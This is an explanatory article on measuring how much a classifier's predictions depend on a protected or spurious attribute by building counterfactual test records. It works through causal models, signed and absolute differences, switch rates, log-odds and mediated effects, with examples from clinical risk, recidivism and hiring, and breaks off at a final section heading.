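# Measuring how far a classifier's predictions depend on one attribute, by changing that attribute in test data

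## What is measured, and the causal ideas behind it

A classifier is a program that sorts records into categories. Most classifiers do this by giving each record a probability, such as the probability that a child has an infection or that a photograph contains a bicycle. Developers and auditors often want to know how much this probability depends on one attribute of the record, such as a person's race or the colour of an object. One way to find out is to change the attribute in the test data, compute the probability again and take the difference.

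UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, allows the simplest version of this test. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, describe its first version, from 2018, as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the child and converts the sum into a probability. It used five facts, including race, entered as Black or nonblack, and recommended a catheter to obtain a urine sample if the probability was 2% or above. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a nonblack child got a probability of 2.6% and the same child entered as Black got 1.4%. Changing race would lower the prediction by 1.2 percentage points, and the calculator would no longer recommend a catheter. In 2020 the developers added an alert for children whose positive result depended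 on race. In 2022, over concerns about racial bias, they dropped race and added history of infection and duration of fever.

The child's record as observed is the factual record, and the same record with race set to the other value is the counterfactual record. The prediction difference is the probability for the counterfactual record minus the probability for the factual one. In the notation of *CAFP* (2026), a method for evening out such differences after training, the two probabilities are $f(x, a)$ and $f(x, 1-a)$, where $a$ is the attribute, coded 0 or 1, and $x$ is everything else in the record. Keeping $x$ fixed is reasonable if the attribute affects nothing else in the record. But nationality, for example, may affect income, so a person with a different nationality might also have had a different income. Estimating that income requires a causal model.

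### Why auditors look beyond group averages

The more familiar kind of audit compares groups of people. The group gap is the difference in average prediction between people observed with each value of the attribute. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, or $P(\hat{Y} \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A=1)$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ the attribute. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, or $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for both $y=1$ and $y=0$, where $Y$ is the true outcome, equal to 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for people without it.

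Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, report the larger of the two gaps in these rates for a model trained on tables of data, with race as the attribute. This gap was 0.171 on the UTICalc records and 0.315 on COMPAS, a set of records of Florida defendants from which the model predicts reoffending within two years.

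Such figures do not show whether a model responds to the attribute, because groups can differ in other ways that affect the prediction. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If the two classes are equally common, even a perfect classifier predicts "vertical" for 90% of the green images and 10% of the red ones, a group gap of 0.8. Yet when the researchers changed only the colour of the bars, the network's predictions stayed the same, because it had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, a widely known explanation method that relies on correlations, nonetheless gave colour a score of 1.0.

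Auditors still need the group gap, since it records who gets the worse results, whatever the reason. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows how the two quantities fit together when the score is linear, meaning that each feature of an application has a weight $w$ and the weighted features simply add up. Compare one application's score with the score it would get if its protected features $x_j$ took a baseline value $\beta_j$. The shift is $\sum_j w_j(x_j - \beta_j)$. Average this shift within each group, subtract one average from the other, and the baseline cancels:

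$$\sum_j w_j\left(\bar{x}_j^{\text{priv}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{disadv}}\right)$$

This is the part of the gap in average scores that comes from the protected features, and the rest comes from the remaining features. An auditor with only the group gap could not separate the two parts or tell which applicants the protected features had affected most. For a non-linear classifier, the gap does not generally split so simply, which is another reason to compute both the gap and the effect of changing the protected features.

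### Protected and spurious attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. Which attributes to protect is a legal or ethical judgement. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes that judgement as given and does not try to derive it from the data.

A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the data but does not cause it, so changing the attribute leaves the true label unchanged. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) gives an example using pictures of handwritten 3s and 4s, in which the digit and its colour together determine the label, while a 90-degree rotation is only correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the rotation will do well only on pictures where that correlation holds.

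An attribute can be both protected and spurious. Kumar and colleagues also used a collection of tweets in which the author's race, a protected attribute, correlated with whether the tweet was positive or negative. They expected race to be spurious here because changing it should not change the tweet's sentiment. But protected attributes are not always spurious, as a loan example from Kusner and colleagues shows. If prejudiced employers turn away members of one race, those people will be more likely to be out of work and to default. Race then affects the true outcome, and an accurate classifier may well respond to it. A prediction difference for a spurious attribute is therefore a mistake about the label, while one for a protected attribute may reflect a real pattern and still be unacceptable.

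Correlated data can make it hard to establish that an attribute is spurious. Kumar and colleagues tried two estimators on the digit pictures, which were built so that rotation had no effect on the label. When rotation agreed with the combination of digit and colour in 99% of the pictures, the estimated effects were 0.27 and 0.31.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that say how each variable is produced from its causes. The version that Kusner and colleagues take from Judea Pearl consists of background variables $U$, which are unobserved and not caused by any observed variable; the observed variables $V$; and one function for each observed variable. A diagram of the model, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, must contain no loops.

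Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, offer a very small model, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a classifier to predict from people's income whether they have committed fraud, and an auditor wants to know whether it discriminates by nationality. Nationality $N$ is 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, and income $I$ lies on a scale from 0 to 1:

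$$N = U_N, \qquad I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I$$

Being local adds 0.2 to income, and the background factor $U_I$ covers everything else that makes one person's income differ from another's.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The intervention $do(N=0)$ replaces the equation for nationality with $N=0$ and leaves the equation for income unchanged. If $U_I$ averages zero, average income is 0.5 under $do(N=0)$ and 0.7 under $do(N=1)$. In this model, the averages among people observed to be immigrants and locals are also 0.5 and 0.7, but only because nationality is exogenous, meaning that it has no cause among the other variables and shares no hidden cause with them.

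A confounder, which is a common cause of the attribute and other variables, breaks that agreement. Goyal and colleagues imagine a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because busy streets contain both. A bicycle detector will then give higher probabilities, on average, to photographs with cars. If editing out the cars leaves the probabilities unchanged, the detector was not relying on cars. A mediator lies on a path from the attribute to the prediction. Income is a mediator in the fraud example, so nationality can influence the predicted probability through income even if the classifier's input has no column for nationality. Changing the attribute may change its mediators but does not change its confounders.

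### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Interventions describe what would happen to a population, but an audit of individual predictions requires estimating what one person's record would have looked like with a different value of the attribute. Valério and colleagues give the example of Bob, a local with an income of 0.9. The classifier assigns him a 0.2 probability of fraud. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

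1. Infer the background factors from the observed record. Bob is local, so $U_N = 1$, and his income gives $U_I = 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$.
2. Set the attribute to its new value. The equation for nationality becomes $N = 0$.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it, keeping the background factors. Bob's income becomes $I = 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 = 0.7$.

The counterfactual record therefore describes an immigrant with an income of 0.7. The auditor passes it to the classifier. If the classifier again predicts 0.2, Bob's prediction does not depend on his nationality. If it instead predicts 0.3, the prediction difference is 0.1.

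Bob's counterfactual income is 0.7, although the average immigrant in this model has 0.5, because Bob earns 0.2 more than the average local and the calculation keeps that difference. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that a counterfactual differs from an ordinary intervention because it keeps the background factors fixed at the values that produced the observed record. Comparing Bob with a real immigrant who earns 0.9 would not isolate the effect of nationality, because that person's background factor is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.2.

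Bob's record determines his background factor exactly, but many people's records do not determine theirs. Kusner and colleagues modelled 21,790 American law students and assumed that an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", affects their school grades and admission test scores. A student's grades are compatible with a range of values for knowledge, so the first step produces a probability distribution over those values, and the last step produces a distribution of counterfactual records.

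The answer also depends on the equations. If being local added 0.3 to income instead of 0.2, Bob's background factor would be 0.1 and his counterfactual income 0.6. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observed distribution, and that even experiments on every variable would in general leave counterfactual assumptions untestable. It can also be unclear what the counterfactual is. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) raises this problem for race, where the counterfactual could be a world in which a Black man was born to White parents, one in which his parents were themselves born to White parents, or one in which the change lies further back. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes. They say that experiments that swap the names on job applications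 change one of these, the race that an employer perceives.

### Counterfactual fairness, and measuring departures from it

Kusner and colleagues used the three-step calculation to define a criterion. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction that a person would get if the causal model set the attribute to $a'$ and recomputed what follows from it. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with observed features $x$ and attribute value $a$,

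$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

whichever prediction $y$ and whichever possible attribute value $a'$ one picks. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides, because both sides concern the same person. In words, the prediction must have the same distribution whether the attribute keeps its actual value or takes another. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in terms of university admissions: each female applicant must have the same chance of a place as she would have had as a man, and each male applicant the same chance as he would have had as a woman.

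Leaving the attribute out of the classifier does not guarantee this. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer predicts accidents $Y$. Aggressive driving $U$ causes accidents and also a taste for red cars $X$. People of a certain race $A$ buy more red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, so that $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and $Y = \gamma U$. A linear model fitted to car colour alone predicts $\lambda X$, and changing a person's race from $a$ to $a'$ moves the prediction by $\lambda\alpha(a' - a)$. A model fitted to both colour and race predicts

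$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U$$

which does not move at all. The model that takes race as an input is counterfactually fair and the one that omits it is not. An auditor who switched the entry for race but left the colour of the car alone would get both verdicts the wrong way round.

Counterfactual fairness is also distinct from demographic parity. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, argues against a published claim that the two are equivalent. Silva considers a predictor that standardises a normally distributed feature within each group, $\hat{Y} = (X - \mu_A)/\sigma_A$. Predictions in both groups then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so demographic parity holds, but this does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. If someone scores 1.5, their expected score had they belonged to the other group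 is $1.5\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the feature's values in the two worlds. The score stays at 1.5 if $\rho = 1$, but its expected value falls to 0 if $\rho = 0$. We cannot estimate $\rho$ from data because no one is observed in both worlds. Counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity either. A predictor based only on variables that the attribute does not cause is counterfactually fair, but if those variables correlate with the attribute, average predictions will differ between groups.

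Counterfactual fairness is a yes-or-no condition, and a classifier violates it if changing the attribute changes the prediction for even one person. A change in one child's predicted risk from 2.6% to 2.5% violates it, as does a change from 2.6% to 1.4%. For practical work, *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses a looser version from 2017, which accepts any difference up to a tolerance $\delta$. Robertson and colleagues set no threshold and report the distribution of the absolute differences across people. The closer this distribution is to zero, the closer the classifier is to meeting the criterion. An average of the signed differences is harder to interpret, because it can be zero when half the people gain from the change and half lose.

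Researchers have since used the same comparison in other settings. Two years after Kusner and colleagues published the criterion, Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect, the average change in an image classifier's output when a concept such as colour or the presence of a car is switched. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues used the change in predicted probability to measure reliance on spurious attributes in images and text. In 2025 Robertson and colleagues applied the absolute difference to a model for tabular data that they had trained to remove the effects of protected attributes. In 2026 Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran used the average absolute difference on the infection and defendant records. Researchers also test language models this way. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed patients' gender and names in emergency department cases while keeping the clinical details fixed. *Aligning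 Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapted the criterion to open-ended answers, where it requires similar behaviour on the task rather than identical text.

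## Choosing which number to report

Suppose an auditor has $n$ test records and a counterfactual version of each. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the classifier gives to factual record $i$, and $p_i'$ for the probability that it gives to the counterfactual record. The prediction difference for that record is

$$d_i = p_i' - p_i$$

Researchers who study people can rarely calculate such a difference. The UCLA blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice writes the effect of a decision on an individual $u$ as $Y(1,u) - Y(0,u)$, the outcome with the decision minus the outcome without it, but only one of those outcomes happens. A classifier can score both the original record and the counterfactual one, so an auditor can subtract one score from the other, although the auditor may have constructed the counterfactual record incorrectly.

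The harder choice is how to summarise $n$ differences. For example, suppose four invented loan applicants all have $A=0$. The classifier predicts each applicant's probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Factual probability | Counterfactual probability | Prediction difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.14 | approval becomes refusal |
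| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | −0.14 | approval becomes refusal |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.14 | still refused |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.66 | +0.14 | still approved |

One common summary of these figures is zero, and another is two thirds.

### Signed and absolute averages

The signed mean difference is the average change in one fixed direction, from $A=0$ to $A=1$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i d_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a_i = 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } a_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

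The factor $s_i$ reverses the sign of the difference for records that already have $A=1$. Without it, a classifier that gave everyone 0.1 more when $A=1$ could appear not to depend on $A$, because changing the attribute would raise the output by 0.1 for records with $A=0$ and lower it by 0.1 for records with $A=1$. Goyal and colleagues also adjust the signs before averaging. The average estimates $\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(A=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(A=0)]$, where $f$ is the classifier's output. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect, and the causal concept effect is the same quantity for a concept in an image.

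For the four applicants, the signed mean is $(-0.14 - 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.14)/4 = 0$. The classifier favours neither value of the attribute on average, but only because the opposite changes cancel.

The mean absolute difference ignores the sign of each change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|$$

The mean absolute change for the applicants is 0.14. It can be zero only if every prediction in the test set stays the same, so it detects effects that cancel in the signed mean, but it does not show who gains. It also tends to be too high when the predictions or the counterfactual records are noisy, because random errors cannot cancel once their signs are removed.

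The two averages are more informative together than either is alone. The signed mean is never larger in size than the mean absolute difference, and the two are equal in size only when every change is in the same direction. A signed mean of 0.13 with a mean absolute difference of 0.14 would suggest a fairly consistent advantage for one group. The applicants' signed mean of 0 and mean absolute difference of 0.14 suggest that the effect differs from person to person, and the next step is to find out what distinguishes the people who gain from those who lose.

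Anderson and colleagues call the mean absolute difference the $cf_{\text{score}}$ and use the formula just given, in other symbols. Kumar and colleagues use ΔProb for the change in predicted probability when a spurious attribute changes. They define it in words, without absolute value signs, but they add $1 - \Delta\text{Prob}$ to the accuracy scores when choosing between models, which makes sense only if ΔProb is a magnitude. In the notation above, then, $\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i|$. The measure goes back at least to Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, who took a larger change in probability to mean greater dependence on the spurious concept.

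The name "total effect" is more likely to mislead. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the mean absolute difference, so a total effect of zero means the predictor is counterfactually fair. Anderson and colleagues use it for the signed difference. An average of signed differences can be zero just because gains and losses balance, so readers need to check the formula when comparing figures from different papers.

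Some auditors square the differences instead. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) averages the squares, and Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Matrix Reloaded*, also take the square root, which returns the figure to the scale of probabilities:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

The root mean square difference gives large changes more weight because it squares each change before averaging. For the four applicants it is again 0.14, because all four changes are the same size. If one applicant's probability had moved by 0.56 and the others' had not moved, the mean absolute difference would still be 0.14, but the root mean square would be 0.28. The root mean square therefore suits an auditor who thinks one large change is worse than several small ones.

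### Changes in decisions

An applicant who receives a letter of refusal may care little whether the probability was 0.48 or 0.41. Pinto and colleagues therefore count decisions. Their counterfactual confusion matrix sorts records into four groups: consistent positives ($CP$), consistent negatives ($CN$), records that switch to positive ($SP$) and records that switch to negative ($SN$). Three rates follow:

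$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{SP + SN}{n}, \qquad \text{positive switch rate} = \frac{SP}{SP + CN}, \qquad \text{negative switch rate} = \frac{SN}{SN + CP}$$

The positive switch rate is the share of original refusals that become approvals when the attribute changes, and the negative switch rate is the share of original approvals that become refusals. Two of the three approved applicants switch and the one refused applicant does not, so the negative switch rate is 2/3, the positive switch rate is 0 and the overall switch rate is 1/2. The share of applicants approved falls from 75% to 25%, even though the signed mean difference in probability is zero.

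These rates depend heavily on the threshold. If the lender approved anyone with a probability of at least 0.4, all three approvals would remain approvals after the attribute changed, and the one refusal would become an approval. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender would refuse all four applicants in both versions, and every switch rate that is defined would be zero. The classifier is the same in both cases, so switch rates describe a classifier together with a decision rule, and an auditor should recompute them if the rule changes.

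Measures computed from predicted labels also miss any change in score that stays on one side of the threshold. Pinto and colleagues imagine a group whose positive cases score 90% and whose counterfactual versions score 55%. With a threshold of 50%, no decision changes, even though the score falls by 35 percentage points. When Anderson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to weaken the influence of race, the average effect of race on one set of infection records fell by 0.021, but no predicted label changed.

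Other authors call the switch rate a flip rate or a prediction change rate. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies it to a spurious attribute, the view from which a radiographer takes the X-ray. The rate rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation between view and disease in the training data. It stayed flat when they randomly altered the images instead, which suggests that the classifier was responding to the view and not just to any change.

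*Instability Floors* (2026), which audits clinical agents built on language models, also uses a flip rate as its main measure. The paper proposes a narrower version that counts only pairs in which clinicians would accept both decisions. This would separate sensitivity to a patient's demographics from ordinary clinical error, but clinicians have not yet agreed on the acceptable ranges.

The direction of a switch and the meaning of "positive" also matter. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) treats a case as positive discrimination if a member of the protected group gets a favourable decision that would have been unfavourable had they not belonged to the group. Pinto and colleagues suggest that a high positive switch rate in one group may indicate bias against that group. That is reasonable for loans, where people want a positive decision.

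Switch rates have the opposite meaning when the classifier predicts reoffending. Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on the Florida defendants' records without the race column. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Of the Caucasian defendants whom it predicted would not reoffend, about 42% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American, on average across the causal models that the researchers considered most plausible. Of the African-American defendants whom it predicted would reoffend, about 37% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Caucasian. Both figures point to a disadvantage for African-Americans, even though the first is a high positive switch rate among Caucasians.

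If the true outcomes are available, an auditor can also check whether the switches affect correct predictions. Pinto and colleagues did this for a model that predicts complications after heart surgery, with smoking as the attribute. The model detected 74.6% of complications in non-smokers and 71.4% in smokers, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. When the researchers changed smokers to non-smokers, the model predicted complications for 22.8% of those it had correctly predicted would have none. When they changed non-smokers to smokers, the model no longer predicted 13.7% of the complications it had correctly predicted before. The researchers let every other feature change along with smoking, so these rates do not isolate the effect of smoking, but they do show a pattern that is not visible in the small gap in detection rates.

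### Probabilities or log-odds

All the averages so far use probabilities, but many classifiers first compute a score on another scale, such as log-odds, and then convert it to a probability. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but moves 0.98 only to 0.988. These two changes are the same size in log-odds, but in probability the first is about 16 times the second.

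In a logistic regression such as the first version of UTICalc, changing only the race entry shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every child, provided the formula just adds up its terms. In the made-up example of a child whose risk fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, the log-odds fell by 0.63. The same shift would lower the risk of a child who started at 30% to about 19%, a fall of 11 percentage points instead of 1.2. Unlike the average change in log-odds, the average change in probability therefore depends on how many high-risk children are in the test data.

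Switching from probability to log-odds can even reverse which group the classifier appears to favour. Suppose one person's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's falls from 0.98 to 0.95. The signed mean change is +0.035 in probability but −0.27 in log-odds.

For most audits, probability is the better choice because people's treatment depends on it. Log-odds are useful for studying the classifier itself, for instance to compare how strongly it responds to an attribute in easy and difficult cases. Anderson and colleagues mention a difference between raw scores as one output researchers could track when tracing an effect through a model's layers. But a change in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the log-odds by 2.3, and a few such records can dominate an average even if no decision depends on them. Log-odds are also infinite when the probability is exactly 0 or 1.

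A small change in probability can also change the decision, as in the UTICalc example, where a fall of 1.2 percentage points reversed the recommendation. The mean difference is worth reporting together with the threshold and the switch rate.

### Attributes with more than two values

For race with six categories, "the other value" no longer picks out one counterfactual record. Pinto and colleagues generate at least one for each of the other categories, so at least five per person. Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values $a$ and $b$ as

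$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(A=a)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(A=b)]$$

and also compare a base value with all the others combined. (Their printed formula divides the sum over the other values by $N$, the number of values. Since there are only $N-1$ others, an ordinary average would divide by $N-1$.) Combining the other values brings back the problem of cancellation. If the average prediction is 0.50 for the base value, 0.60 for a second value and 0.40 for a third, the combined signed effect is zero.

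Auditors can avoid this by reporting each pair separately or by averaging the sizes of the differences over pairs. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tests a language model that grades call-centre staff from transcripts, computes its flip rate over all pairs of values. Six values make 15 pairs, so if five versions of a transcript pass and one fails, the decision differs in 5 of the 15 pairs, a flip rate of one third. An auditor who instead counted a flip whenever any versions disagreed would record a full flip for this transcript. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents discriminate when they act, defines both forms and treats the pairwise one as primary.

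*AgentFairBench* also reports a "mean absolute score difference", but with six groups this is the range between the highest and lowest scores. Adding groups can widen this range but never narrow it, even if the scores differ only by chance, so the paper compares it with the range that noise produces across the same number of groups. The paper also reports differences from a chosen reference group, because these correspond to the comparisons in regulatory tests and the range does not.

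### Whose differences to average

The averages above include everyone in the test data, but the effect of an attribute can differ between people who have it and people who do not. Suppose 80% of the records have $A=0$, and changing them to $A=1$ would raise their predictions by 0.02 on average. The other 20% have $A=1$, and their predictions are on average 0.12 higher than they would be with $A=0$. The signed mean over everyone is $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.04$, which describes neither group well. If the two groups were the same size, the signed mean for the same classifier would be 0.07.

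Statisticians call the two group averages the average treatment effect in the treated (people observed with $A=1$) and the average treatment effect in the untreated (people observed with $A=0$) (*Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*, 2024). Both compare $A=1$ with $A=0$ and differ only in whose records they use.

The number to report should depend on the complaint. If women say that a hiring model marks them down, the relevant number is the average change in the model's prediction when women's records are changed to describe men. An average over all applicants better measures how much the model relies on sex overall. This overall average can be small even when the average for women is large, particularly if women are a minority of applicants, so a fairness audit should report the figure for each group as well as the overall one.

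### The distribution and the largest differences

Even within one group, very different patterns of individual effects can have the same average. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots four patterns with an average effect of 0.1. In the first, everyone's effect is 0.1. In the second, effects vary between 0 and 0.2. The third has large effects in both directions, and in the fourth most people have no effect while a small minority have a large one. These plots are hypothetical because individual effects are usually impossible to observe, but an auditor who has predictions for each case before and after the attribute is changed can plot the actual effects.

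The choice of number matters most when the average difference is small. A mean absolute difference of 0.005 could mean that every prediction moves by half a percentage point, or that one prediction in 100 moves by 50 points. A histogram of the differences would distinguish the two. If there is room for only a few figures, the median, the 95th percentile and the share of records above some tolerance convey most of what the histogram shows. The maximum is the closest match to counterfactual fairness, which a single changed prediction violates, but it may come from one badly constructed counterfactual record, so the auditor should read the most extreme pairs before reporting it.

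Gelman and colleagues also plot effects against a characteristic of the individual, and find it useful to consider effects that appear only above a threshold or are largest in the middle of the range. An auditor could plot prediction differences against age or the factual probability to see where the classifier is most sensitive to the attribute.

Comparing the overall distribution of factual scores with that of counterfactual scores is a different exercise. Pinto and colleagues suggest doing so with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

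$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of factual and counterfactual scores in band $i$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. But they can be identical even if individuals' scores change. If one person moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and another from 0.7 to 0.3, the divergence is zero and the mean absolute difference is 0.4. For measuring reliance, the pairs should stay together.

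### When two attributes interact

So far only one attribute has changed at a time. Suppose a lender's classifier gives a Black woman a 0.40 probability of repaying a loan. With her sex changed the probability is 0.42, and with her race changed it is 0.43. With both changed it is 0.70. An auditor who tested the attributes separately would report effects of 0.02 and 0.03 and might well pass the classifier, although the same applicant as a White man would score 0.30 higher. The part that the separate tests miss is the interaction:

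$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{sex only}) - f(\text{race only}) + f(\text{neither}) = 0.70 - 0.42 - 0.43 + 0.40 = 0.25$$

The share of the 0.30 that is due to sex has no single correct value. Changing sex adds 0.02 if race stays the same, but 0.27 if race has already changed. One could average over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, which assigns 0.145 to sex and 0.155 to race, adding up to 0.30. However, a classifier in which sex always added 0.145 and race always added 0.155 would get the same attribution, and it would treat Black men and White women quite differently from this one.

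An attribute's effect can also change direction depending on another feature. In the digit pictures that Kumar and colleagues built, the label is 1 for a red 3 or a green 4 and 0 for a green 3 or a red 4. For a perfect classifier, changing either the colour or the digit reverses the prediction, but changing both does not. If 3s and 4s are equally common, the signed mean difference for colour is zero, because turning a green digit red raises the prediction for every 3 and lowers it for every 4. The mean absolute difference is 1, the maximum. Reporting only the signed mean would make it seem that the classifier does not use colour, although every prediction depends on it.

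When an audit covers several protected attributes, the auditor should score combinations of changes as well as single changes. Two attributes with two values each require only four predictions per person, including the original. Ten such attributes would require 1,024, so the auditor would have to choose combinations in advance, starting with those named in the law or in earlier complaints.

### Which summary answers which question

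| Question | Summary | Four applicants | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier favour one value on average? | Signed mean difference | 0 | Opposite effects that cancel |
| How far does a prediction move on average? | Mean absolute difference (ΔProb, $cf_{\text{score}}$) | 0.14 | Who gains, and whether a few people account for most of it |
| How far do predictions move if large changes count for more? | Root mean square difference | 0.14 | Who gains |
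| How strongly does the underlying score respond? | Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.58 | Whether the change matters in practice |
| How many decisions would change? | Switch rate | 2 of 4 | Changes that do not cross the threshold |
| How many approvals would become refusals? | Negative switch rate | 2 of 3 | Refusals that would become approvals |
| How many refusals would become approvals? | Positive switch rate | 0 of 1 | Approvals that would become refusals |
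| Is one group affected more than the other? | Any of the above, for each group separately | All four have $A=0$ | Differences within a group |
| Are a few people affected far more than the rest? | Histogram, 95th percentile, maximum | 0.14 for everyone | Combined effects of several attributes |
| Do two attributes have an effect together that neither has alone? | Interaction | Needs a second attribute | Attributes that the auditor did not change |

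## Deciding what else changes when the attribute changes

The size of a prediction difference depends on how the auditor constructs the counterfactual record. Suppose an auditor is testing whether a hiring classifier relies on sex. The auditor could change only the entry for sex, or could also change whatever sex has affected, such as work experience if women in this workforce take more career breaks. The classifier can give quite different predictions for the two versions, and the auditor can use them to answer different questions about discrimination.

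A small invented example shows how far apart they can be. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let $X$ be work experience on a scale where 0 is typical for women. The classifier predicts whether the employer will want to interview the applicant:

$$\text{log-odds} = -0.5 + 0.8A + X, \qquad X = A + U$$

The first equation describes the classifier. The second describes the workforce, in which being a man adds 1 to experience and the background factor $U$ represents everything else that affects experience. A woman with $U=0$ has 0 experience, so her log-odds are −0.5 and her probability is 0.378.

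If the auditor changes $A$ to 1 and leaves her experience at 0, the log-odds rise to 0.3 and the probability to 0.574. If her experience also rises to 1 in response, the log-odds rise to 1.3 and the probability to 0.786. Calculated from the unrounded probabilities, the prediction difference is 0.197 with experience held fixed and 0.408 with experience allowed to respond. If the employer interviews anyone with a probability of at least 0.6, she gets an interview only if her experience changes too.

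### Total, direct and indirect effects

The classifier's output is $f(a, X_{a'})$ when the entry for sex is $a$ and experience has the value it would have had if sex were $a'$. Four outputs are possible for this woman.

| Output | Entry for sex | Experience | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(0, X_0)$ | Woman | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| $f(1, X_0)$ | Man | 0 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| $f(0, X_1)$ | Woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
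| $f(1, X_1)$ | Man | 1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |

The standard effects are differences between these outputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= f(1, X_1) - f(0, X_0) = 0.408 \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= f(1, X_0) - f(0, X_0) = 0.197 \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= f(0, X_1) - f(0, X_0) = 0.245
\end{aligned}$$

The auditor can calculate the direct effect without knowing what else sex affects, because the factual record already contains $X_0$. The total and indirect effects require $X_1$, which nobody has observed, so the auditor needs a causal model to estimate it.

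In a natural direct effect, each person's mediators stay at the values they would have had anyway. A controlled direct effect instead sets the mediators to a value that the auditor chooses for everyone. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) illustrates the difference with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The controlled direct effect is the difference in results between all applicants reporting that they are male and all reporting that they are female, when everyone has to apply to the mathematics department. For the natural direct effect, applicants choose their own departments and only the sex they report changes. In the hiring example, the controlled direct effect is 0.197 at an experience of 0 but only 0.040 at an experience of 3, where probabilities are already above 0.9.

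The direct and indirect effects above add up to 0.442, which is more than the total of 0.408. They add up exactly on the log-odds scale, since 0.8 plus 1 is 1.8, but the same change in log-odds changes a probability less as the probability approaches 1. To split the total exactly, the auditor can measure the effect of experience after changing the entry for sex. This effect is $0.786 - 0.574$, or 0.211 when calculated from unrounded probabilities, and adding the direct effect of 0.197 gives 0.408. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) defines the indirect effect this second way, with the sign reversed. An auditor who reports both effects should therefore give the formulas.

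### What each effect shows about discrimination

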